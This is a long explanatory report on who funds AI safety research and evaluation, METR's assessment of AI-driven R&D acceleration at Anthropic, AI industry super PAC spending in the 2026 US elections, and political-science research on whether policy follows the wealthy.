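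Some of these grants fund organisations that journalists and officials treat as neutral. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to analyse its agents' attack on Hugging Face, received $36 million in November 2025. Epoch AI, which supplies the data behind Stanford's count of industry models, lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. The donors have also backed the other side of the argument, with a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017 to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory.

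In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was also funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in federal departments and for committees in both houses of Congress. That December Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a large research institute, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year and had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

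The donors do not deny having influence. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote in 2024 that without its grantees "policymakers would have been slower to act" on chatbots, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he argues that philanthropy should build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators can later hire the people it trained. A spokesperson told Roytburg that the organisation supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wants the technology's benefits. Funders have a reason to exaggerate their success, so Berger's claim about policymakers is not proof, but it is consistent with Politico's reporting.

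Sacks went further and claimed that the money had changed public opinion. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China saw more benefit than harm in AI, compared with 39% in the United States. The same poll, reproduced in Stanford's AI Index for 2025, found 40% in Canada and 36% in the Netherlands. A campaign aimed mainly at Washington is unlikely to have made the Dutch more sceptical than the Americans. If Sacks were right, Americans should also worry most about the dangers the donors talk about. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes in defence of effective altruism, told Roytburg that people mostly worry about cheating, bias and jobs. Extinction also came last in the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, which supports his claim.

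The donors' own stakes are harder to interpret than Sacks's. Moskovitz and Tuna invested in Anthropic. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* reports that in 2025 they moved a stake worth $500 million into a non-profit vehicle, so a rise in Anthropic's value would give them more to donate rather than to spend. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of its staff have close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants. These ties don't show which policy would serve the donors' own interests, because strict rules could hurt Anthropic or hold back its rivals.

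Foundations with different concerns fund other critics. Longterm Wiki's *Humanity AI — Total Funding Raised* (2026) describes Humanity AI as a coalition of foundations that has pledged $500 million over five years. Longterm Wiki's *MacArthur Foundation* (2026) records a $2 million grant from the same programme to AI Now, which regards talk of AGI as a myth that helps the companies. If foundation money were enough to discredit a warning about extinction, it would also discredit AI Now's warnings about corporate power.

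### Did the money change minds or choose them?

A funder can end up surrounded by people who agree with it without changing anyone's opinion, simply by paying those who already agreed. Let *G* be the percentage of a funder's grantees who hold some view, and *N* the percentage among similar researchers without grants. Let *G*₀ be the percentage of grantees who would have held the view even without the money. Then

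$$G - N = (G - G_0) + (G_0 - N)$$

Grantees may hold different views from other researchers because the grants changed their minds (persuasion) or because people who already held those views were more likely to get grants (selection). Suppose 90% of grantees think AI could cause a catastrophe, compared with 40% of other researchers. If 80% of the grantees would have thought so without the grants, selection accounts for 40 points of the 50-point gap and persuasion for the other 10.

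Nobody can observe *G*₀ directly, but researchers could estimate it. The simplest way is to read what people published before they had the money. A stronger method is to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should have started with similar opinions. Researchers could also check whether people change their views after a grant runs out. These methods would work equally well for Google's grants and Coefficient Giving's, but comparing winners with near misses requires funders to release their lists of rejected applicants.

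Stuart Russell warned about superhuman AI in a 2014 newspaper article with Stephen Hawking, two years before Open Philanthropy gave his new centre at Berkeley about $5.6 million. Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal received $2.4 million for safety research in 2017, but he says he began to take the danger of losing control of AI seriously only after ChatGPT appeared, more than five years later. This timing suggests that the grants did not buy either man's opinion. But both are eminent professors, so their cases are poor evidence of how funding affects younger researchers, who have more to lose when a grant ends.

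Donors can still change a debate just by choosing whom to fund. Berger told Smith that organisations such as Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support." Their staff might have held the same opinions in other jobs, but they would not have been writing reports, briefing senators or training fellows. Donors have therefore increased the number of people who warn about AI for a living, just as companies have increased the number who build it. The number of experts a lawmaker finds on each side depends partly on grants.

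### Institutes that test AI for governments

Britain and the United States have tried to get advice that does not depend on companies or donors. The British government set up its institute for testing AI in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American institute began at about the same time, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments pay for both institutes, but the institutes need companies' permission to test models before release. They also recruit from a small pool of people. Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung, who became the British institute's chief scientist and chief technology officer, had both worked at OpenAI. Paul Christiano, the American institute's first head of safety, had also worked there and had founded the Alignment Research Center, which received money from Open Philanthropy.

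Thirty countries, along with the United Nations and other international bodies, nominated advisers to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence that Bengio chairs. Its authors are mostly academics who work from published research, so they do not need a company's permission to write. But when companies don't publish something, they have little to review. Bengio is also one of the best-known people warning of catastrophe. The UN's own panel on AI has run into the same problem as the think tanks. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close links to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed.

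| Body | Who pays | How it sees unreleased models | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | By agreement with companies | Civil servants, including former company researchers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government | By agreement with companies | Officials, including former company researchers |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments | It doesn't; authors use published evidence | Mostly academics |
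| METR | Foundations and private donors | By agreement with companies | Researchers, some with friends at the companies |

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, started inside Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center and became independent in 2023. It now works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. If METR and the government institutes reached the same conclusion about a model, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because they share methods and people.

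METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no cash from them but accepts free use of their models. According to its donations page, it also refuses gifts from employees of leading AI companies. METR reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Even donations from foundations may soon depend on the industry's success. Smith cites an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Giving away 10% of that each year would amount to about $37 billion. Smith names Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation as the likely main channels, though Berger told him he had basically no idea how much his organisation would receive. The Next Web concludes that scrutiny of AI companies will rise and fall with their valuations. A crash would then reduce testers'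 budgets, possibly just as struggling companies became tempted to cut corners.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly doing the work of building its successors. METR was already inside Anthropic studying this use of AI, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. Amodei also promised in September that outside evaluators would get the kind of access that employees have.

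From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power, headcount and employees' use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released, but did not try those models themselves or ask to. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more than it had expected.

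Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The part of the evidence that outsiders can follow comes from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index, which combines many tests into one score. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before.

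The ratio is very uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for error in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tests are give ratios from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later rise look bigger.

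METR had to rely more on judgement to decide how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as a cause and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80%. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. In informal polls on the company's chat system, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. According to Brinsa, this is compatible with models improving only twice as fast because researchers who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

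Outsiders can check only some of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its safety policy, conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had removed something and whether it mattered. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and admitted that readers had to depend on its judgement "much more than would be ideal."

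Anthropic's reason is believable, since anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would not want to teach rivals how to speed up. But outsiders could not distinguish this motive from commercial secrecy. The cuts were also larger than METR's earlier work had led readers to expect. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that apart from a few marked places the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Sato, a METR employee, wrote much the same about OpenAI's cuts to an evaluation of GPT-5.

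METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) revealed information that Anthropic had left out of its public statements. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that a speedup above two was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, which readers of the August report alone would have had little reason to suspect.

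It is unclear which answer would have suited Anthropic. A finding that its models are improving twice as fast appeals to investors just before a stock-market listing and supports Amodei's call for a slowdown, but it embarrasses the company over its August report. METR (2026) has criticised Anthropic before. In May 2026 it wrote of an earlier risk report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," and complained that a staff survey had too few participants and leading questions.

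The finding reached the public without most of its caveats. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) carried a summary of an Associated Press story. The summary said that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to "an independent monitoring group," but left out the range and the limit to well-specified tasks.

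The blogger SE Gyges (2026) disputes the word "independent" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, some of whom also have desks in the building where METR works. SE Gyges argues that accounting rules would bar auditors with such ties, that free use of models is worth a great deal of money, and that about 35 people cannot watch a company of thousands. He also notes that $10 million of METR's recent funding came from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving funds. He suspects that Coefficient Giving meant the money for METR all along, but admits he cannot prove it. His best argument is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but a bank cannot send its supervisor away.

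The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) attacks METR from the opposite side. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, sees evaluators as partisans who want to control the industry, and complains that METR's chief executive has argued for open borders. Her opinion on immigration does not affect how fast AI models' test scores rise. METR's critics cannot all be right, because some think it is too close to Anthropic to restrain the company, while others expect it to restrain companies too much.

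Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should hold no shares in a company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first standard, but it is less clear that it meets the second. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to cut sensitive findings. A government examiner with legal powers could read the evidence behind those cuts without publishing it, and would answer to elected officials for the conclusion. Trump's June 2026 order on testing created no such power, because participation is voluntary.

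## What AI money did in the 2026 US elections

Besides funding research for lawmakers to read, members of the AI elite paid for advertisements about lawmakers in the 2026 elections. Groups that want stricter AI rules did too. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), Molly White counted $79 million from AI-focused super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. A few years earlier, the industry had spent almost nothing on elections.

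### How a super PAC works

Super PACs can take money from companies as well as individuals and spend it without limit. They may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them, and they must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). They date from 2010, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* that the government may not limit companies' independent spending on elections.

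Non-profits known as 501(c)(4)s, after a section of the tax code, can campaign without naming their donors as long as campaigning is not their main activity. They can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the non-profit as the donor. Critics call such funding *dark money* because voters can't find out who supplied it.

This spending probably changes few votes in general elections. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as letters, phone calls and doorstep visits. Their best estimate of its persuasive effect in general elections was zero. Campaigns had more effect in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't just follow their party. Few of the experiments covered television, so the finding may not apply to a super PAC's advertisements.

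Donating can also improve access to members of Congress. In another experiment, published by Kalla and Broockman in 2016, a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a random selection of them that the attendees were donors. Members of Congress and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often for donors. A group that wants this access has good reason to support candidates who are certain to win.

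Deterring legislators takes even fewer votes. Suppose a legislator thinks sponsoring an AI bill carries a one in ten chance of an attack, and that an attack would cut her chance of keeping her seat by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill then lowers her expected chance of keeping her seat by 2 points, which may be too much for a bill that few voters have heard of. By attacking one of her colleagues, a super PAC can make the risk of an attack seem like one in three, so a single expensive race can influence hundreds of politicians. Innovation Council Action, a group that David Sacks backs, planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

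Finally, spending can make candidates and reporters talk about AI. In a press release quoted by Axios (2026), Anthropic described its donation to a group that favours AI safeguards as one way to "raise the salience of this urgent policy debate". But much of the advertising was poorly suited to that. Fortune (2026) found that the AI and cryptocurrency committees' advertisements in the March 2026 Illinois primaries rarely mentioned either technology.

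### The two networks

The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025 with a promised $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians (Fortune, 2025). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Smaller donors include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity. The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. Its Think Big committee supports Democrats, and its American Mission committee supports Republicans.

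Two former members of Congress set up Public First to counter Leading the Future. It wants stronger safeguards and has fought preemption. It also has a committee for each party, along with a non-profit, Public First Action, that does not disclose its donors. The non-profit said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic (2026) disclosed giving $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Dario Amodei also personally gave $1 million.

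The Brockmans gave their $25 million as individuals. Anthropic gave as a company, but on condition that nobody use the money to influence the election of any candidate. Journalists often describe the two networks as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which oversimplifies who gave the money and on what terms.

Anthropic's condition limits its role less than it may seem. Let *E* be what the non-profit spends on public education and policy work, and *P* what it spends on campaigning. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that lawyers usually read the tax rules as keeping campaigning below half of the total:

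$$\frac{P}{P + E} < \frac{1}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P < E$$

Each dollar of Anthropic's money spent on education allows the non-profit to spend almost another dollar from other donors on campaigning, so the full $40 million would allow nearly $40 million of campaigning. This is an upper limit, because other donors still have to supply the money and, according to Transformer, the non-profit may have to keep campaigning well below half of its spending. Public First Action passed nearly $10 million to one of its super PACs in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

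The policies of the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First Action, are closer than their rivalry suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that both support some rules, including protections for children online. Josh Vlasto, who helps lead Leading the Future, denied that the group opposed state laws and cited its support for New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety. Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, said it would be natural for federal law to preempt state laws if Congress passed a comprehensive law. The networks disagree mainly about how strong federal rules must be before they replace state laws.

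Published totals for AI money differ by tens of millions of dollars because they cover different groups, dates and kinds of payment. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) used a total covering every AI-related super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) added up the FEC records of the two main networks. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) gave a total only for groups that promote AI. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026), from a group that wants tighter limits on political money, counted donations, whether or not the money had been spent.

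| Total | What it counts | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $44 million | Two main networks' spending on candidates | End of June 2026 | CNBC |
| Over $50 million | All AI super PACs' spending | Late June | Rogelberg |
| $50.7 million | Two main networks, primaries only | Late October | Sledge |
| Over $29 million | Spending by groups that promote AI | Late October | Rouhandeh |
| $79 million | All AI super PACs' spending | 3 November | White |
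| Over $180 million | Donations to super PACs and non-profits | September | Campaign Legal Center |

Leading the Future says it raised more than $140 million. It spent roughly $37 million on candidates and had just over $20 million left after the election. The other $80 million or so may include unpaid pledges, running costs and money for its non-profit, Build American AI, none of which appear in totals for spending on candidates.

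### New York's 12th District

The most expensive fight over AI was the Democratic primary in Manhattan on 23 June 2026 for the House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. One candidate, Alex Bores, was a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future supported the version of the act that New York eventually passed, but it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a tougher one. It spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

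Other counts of spending on the same race differ for the reasons already given. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million. Rogelberg gives $27 million because she includes $19 million for Bores from all the groups that favour AI safety rules. Total outside spending on the race, across all candidates and subjects, passed $40 million. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put $10 million behind Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second.

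Neither network got the result it wanted. Leading the Future's target lost, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported. Public First's candidate lost even though the network outspent its rival by almost two to one. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

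The result also cannot show how much either side's money mattered. Bores's share of the vote, *V*, is the sum of three things:

$$V = B + A + S$$

Here *B* is the share he would have won without any AI money, *A* is the effect of the attacks, and *S* is the effect of the support. Suppose he won 35%. He might have started from 30%, lost 5 points to the attacks and gained 10 from the support. If the attacks caused a backlash, he might have started from 25% and gained 5 points from each. Or he might have won 35% without either. All three fit the result, but the $8.1 million Leading the Future spent attacking him would have hurt him in the first case and helped him in the second.

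Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, favours the backlash explanation. He told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him and finished within a few thousand votes of a seat. That rise is evidence for a backlash, but little-known candidates often gain support as a campaign goes on, and Public First was promoting Bores at the same time. Calvin also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate the loss. Lasher had been the favourite, according to Rogelberg, so the two networks quite possibly changed the margin but not the winner.

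Researchers sometimes measure the effect of advertising by comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, whose residents are similar but see different advertisements. That method does not work in Manhattan, which lies in a single market. Regularly polling the same voters and recording which advertisements each had seen would have helped.

The attack may have been aimed more at other politicians than at Manhattan's voters. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that super PACs spend partly to send politicians a signal. Leading the Future signaled that it would attack anyone who writes AI rules without the industry, while Public First signaled that it would help them. Deterrence is hard to detect, since a legislator who drops a bill out of fear has no reason to say so. But Lasher promised to pursue much the same rules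 as Bores. In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia, whom the White House had pressed to drop his AI bill, campaigned against AI super PACs and won that same day.

Researchers could test whether the attacks on Bores deterred other state legislators by checking whether they sponsored fewer AI bills after the attacks began, and whether those planning to run for Congress cut back the most. Public First's support for Bores would complicate the comparison, because it may have encouraged the same legislators.

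### The general election

The two networks spent much less after the primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, although it had $34 million available. Its final total was about $10 million, most of it spent in safe seats. Sledge calculated that 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog that opposes corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres. Another explanation, which can also be true, is that the networks mainly wanted friendly members in the next Congress, and backing candidates who were sure to win was the safest way to get them. By White's count, the contests that AI and cryptocurrency groups entered included 105 whose outcome was never in doubt and 44 that were competitive. The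 105 received only 18% of the money, so they were a cheap way to gain goodwill with many future members.

The AI industry spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other close general election. American Mission and a group that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham, though other counts are as low as $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. The money may have hurt Graham by giving Andrews a line of attack, but Republicans also lost seats they had expected to keep in other states.

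The table lists ten candidates in close races who had help from AI groups. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The Alliance for a Better Future, which appears twice, is a conservative group separate from both networks.

| Race | Candidate | AI backer and sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and a data-centre group, $4.8 million | Lost |
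| Michigan Senate | Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First, $960,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Florida 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First, $857,000 | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Lost |
| Montana 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Lost |
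| North Carolina 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, $509,000, in the primary | Lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First, $600,000 against his opponent | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, about $270,000 | Won |
| Florida 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future, $260,000 | Won |

Seven of the eight Republicans lost and both Democrats won, regardless of which group had helped them. In Florida the networks backed opposite sides, and the Democrat beat a Republican who had received more than three times as much. Democrats won control of the House and the Senate that night, so a candidate's party predicted the result much better than the source or size of the AI money. Crediting Public First with defeating the industry would be as wrong as crediting Leading the Future with defeating Bores.

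Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Such measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the results overstate how unpopular data centres are nationally. Still, a Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, mostly because of the environment and their quality of life. People can oppose data centres without any opinion on how the government should test AI models, so the votes were not an endorsement of Public First's programme either.

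Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He runs OpenAI, whose president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors, so he had little to gain by admitting this. That makes the statement more credible, though he may have wanted to distance OpenAI from unpopular spending. He also spoke before the general election, and if the donors wanted access to the new Congress, nobody could yet have known whether the money was working.

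### The cryptocurrency precedent

Leading the Future copied the method of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Duong (2026) points out in *Big Tech and Crypto Money Is Flooding the Midterm Elections* that the two share a large donor, Andreessen Horowitz. Vlasto used to be Fairshake's spokesman. In 2024 cryptocurrency groups spent about $130 million on congressional races, including $40 million in Ohio, where Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry, lost. Fairshake immediately claimed credit. Congress later passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the value of ordinary money, and many in Washington concluded that the method worked.

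Brown ran again in 2026 for Ohio's other seat. Cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million to stop him, including $40 million to support his opponent, Jon Husted (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*). Brown won. The simplest explanation for both results is the national mood. In 2024, Donald Trump won Ohio by about 11 points while Brown lost by less than 4, so Brown did far better than his party's presidential candidate despite the spending against him. In 2026, the mood favoured Democrats. The money might still have decided the closer 2024 race, but that is a much weaker claim than Fairshake's.

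Fairshake told an industry newsletter that its candidates had won 86 of 93 races (92%) in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. By early July 2026, 25 of the 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future whose primaries were over had won, but Kovacevich notes that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who rarely lose.

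The stablecoin law is better evidence of the cryptocurrency industry's influence than the win rate, but it is not proof. Three House Democrats who each received about $1 million in 2026 had already voted for both of the industry's main bills. The money could have rewarded those votes, or the three could have agreed with the industry anyway. The industry also did not get everything it wanted, since the Senate blocked its other main bill, the Clarity Act, in September 2026.

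A failed political threat can also hurt the group that made it. In 2024 the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career", and Brown's return to the Senate makes that harder to believe. Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) quotes a Politico report that cryptocurrency lobbyists trying to mend relations with Democrats were meeting resentment. AI groups are less exposed to such resentment. White counted $50.2 million of their spending as helping Democrats and $28.8 million as helping Republicans, but close to half of the Democratic figure seems to come from the Bores primary, in which a Democrat was going to win the seat anyway.

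### Lobbying

Companies pay lobbyists directly and must report the cost to Congress every quarter. OpenAI reported $260,000 for federal lobbying in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and about $3 million for the same years. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, reported about $26 million for 2025.

The AI laboratories' lobbying spending is small beside the campaign money. In 2026 Anthropic gave Public First Action more than ten times what it had reported spending on lobbying in 2025. The official lobbying figures are incomplete. Companies list the subjects they lobbied on but report a single total, so the reports don't show how much Meta or Google spent on AI. They also leave out advertising aimed at the public and advisers who fall outside the legal definition of a lobbyist. Lobbyists can work with whoever wins, so the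 defeat of Graham or Husted does not waste a lobbying budget as it does a super PAC's.

### The watchdogs and the donors

The Campaign Legal Center argues that a small group of companies, executives and investors is buying influence over the rules for its own products and drowning out everyone else. The donations are concentrated, with Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans giving Leading the Future at least $75 million, about half of what it says it raised. The centre wants stricter disclosure, better enforcement of the ban on coordinating with candidates and, eventually, a reversal of the legal doctrine that allows unlimited spending.

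The centre also says that a super PAC's spending can decide close races, but the 2026 results give that claim little support. Its claim about officeholders is harder to dismiss because election results can't test it. A senator who won easily with a network's help, or who watched what happened to Bores, may treat the industry with more care. Disclosure would help with both problems. Voters learned that Anthropic had given money to Public First Action only because Anthropic chose to announce it.

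The donors reply that they are defending good policy against well-funded opponents. Vlasto says Congress needs to act while AI is still young, and that his network supports a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". Anthropic said in February that it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while "vast resources" went to groups that oppose regulation, as WYSU (2026) reported. It also argues that companies building AI have a responsibility to help it serve the public good. Each side can say the other started it. Kovacevich thinks Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state laws, while Public First exists to counter Leading the Future.

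The two networks' spending roughly cancelled out in Manhattan, where the winner was someone neither had backed. If that happened everywhere, the harm to the public would be mostly wasted money. But their spending can cancel out only on issues where they disagree. Both accept that companies will keep building more powerful AI, and neither campaigned to stop data centres, the AI question on which voters gave their clearest answer.

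## Whether wealthy interests got the AI policy they wanted

AI donors care more about laws than about who holds office, so government decisions are a better measure of their influence than the November election results. Political scientists have argued for more than a decade about whether American policy follows the wishes of the rich. Their research gives a rough idea of what to expect, but it has almost no data on billionaires, so the evidence on AI has to come from particular policy decisions.

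### Does American policy follow the affluent?

The political scientist Martin Gilens collected national polls from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific policy change. He estimated support for each change among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th income percentiles, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. It did so in 588 of the 1,779 usable cases, or about a third.

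In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page used these cases to work out whose opinions mattered. In essence, they estimated

$$Y = a + b_{50}\,x_{50} + b_{90}\,x_{90} + b_G\,G$$

where *Y* is 1 if the policy changed and 0 if it did not, *x*₅₀ and *x*₉₀ measure support among average and affluent people, and *G* measures how far organised interest groups were for or against the change. Each *b* shows how much one group's position mattered when the positions of the others stayed the same.

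Gilens and Page estimated the influence of average people on US policy at 0.03, against 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups. When one in five affluent people favoured a change, the government made it about 18% of the time, and when four in five did, about 45%. Support among average people made almost no difference, and Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Several newspapers announced that the United States was an oligarchy, which Gilens and Page had not claimed.

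Rich and middle-income Americans mostly want the same policies, however, which makes it very hard to separate their influence. In Gilens's data, the correlation between the two groups' support for policies is 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gilens and Page put it at 0.78 after correcting for errors that the polls had in common.

Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, tested whether Gilens and Page's method could detect average people's influence when their opinions closely match those of the affluent. He generated artificial data in which average people had real influence, with a coefficient of about 0.4, more than half the figure for the affluent. He then ran the same kind of equation on the data many times, and in more than 20% of the runs it estimated average people's influence at essentially zero. The extreme results disappeared when he made the two groups'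 opinions less alike. He also pointed out that the original equation explained less than 10% of the variation in what governments did.

A simpler approach is to count who won. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the rich and the middle were on the same side of 1,594 of the 1,779 policies (89.6%) and disagreed on the other 185.

| Disagreement | Policy adopted | Policy not adopted |
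|---|---|---|
| Rich in favour, middle against (107) | 40 | 67 |
| Middle in favour, rich against (78) | 20 | 58 |

The rich won 98 times (40 adoptions and 58 blocked policies) and the middle class won 87 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Policies that only the rich favoured passed 37% of the time, compared with 26% for those that only the middle class favoured, a larger gap but on the edge of statistical significance. Most wins on both sides came from blocking policies, because it is easier to block a law in the United States than to pass one.

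Counting majorities also hides how strongly people feel. Branham and colleagues report that even when both groups were on the same side, a policy was about 10 percentage points more likely to pass if the rich supported it more than the middle class did. They conclude that the rich have more influence than they should, but not by much.

Peter Enns has challenged the finding on other grounds. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns argued that policy ends up about where it would if officials followed the middle class and ignored the affluent. In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (2026), Enns examined an earlier step in Gilens's work. To separate the groups, Gilens had looked only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 points. Enns shows that this can produce *Simpson's paradox*, in which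 a trend that exists in each part of the data vanishes when the parts are combined. The invented figures below, which give the chance that a policy passes, show how.

| Support among the poor | Policies the rich like more | Policies the poor like more | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | none | 30% |
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 30% |
| 80% | none | 30% | 30% |

In both middle columns, a 30-point increase in support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 15 points. In the last column, the poor seem to have no influence.

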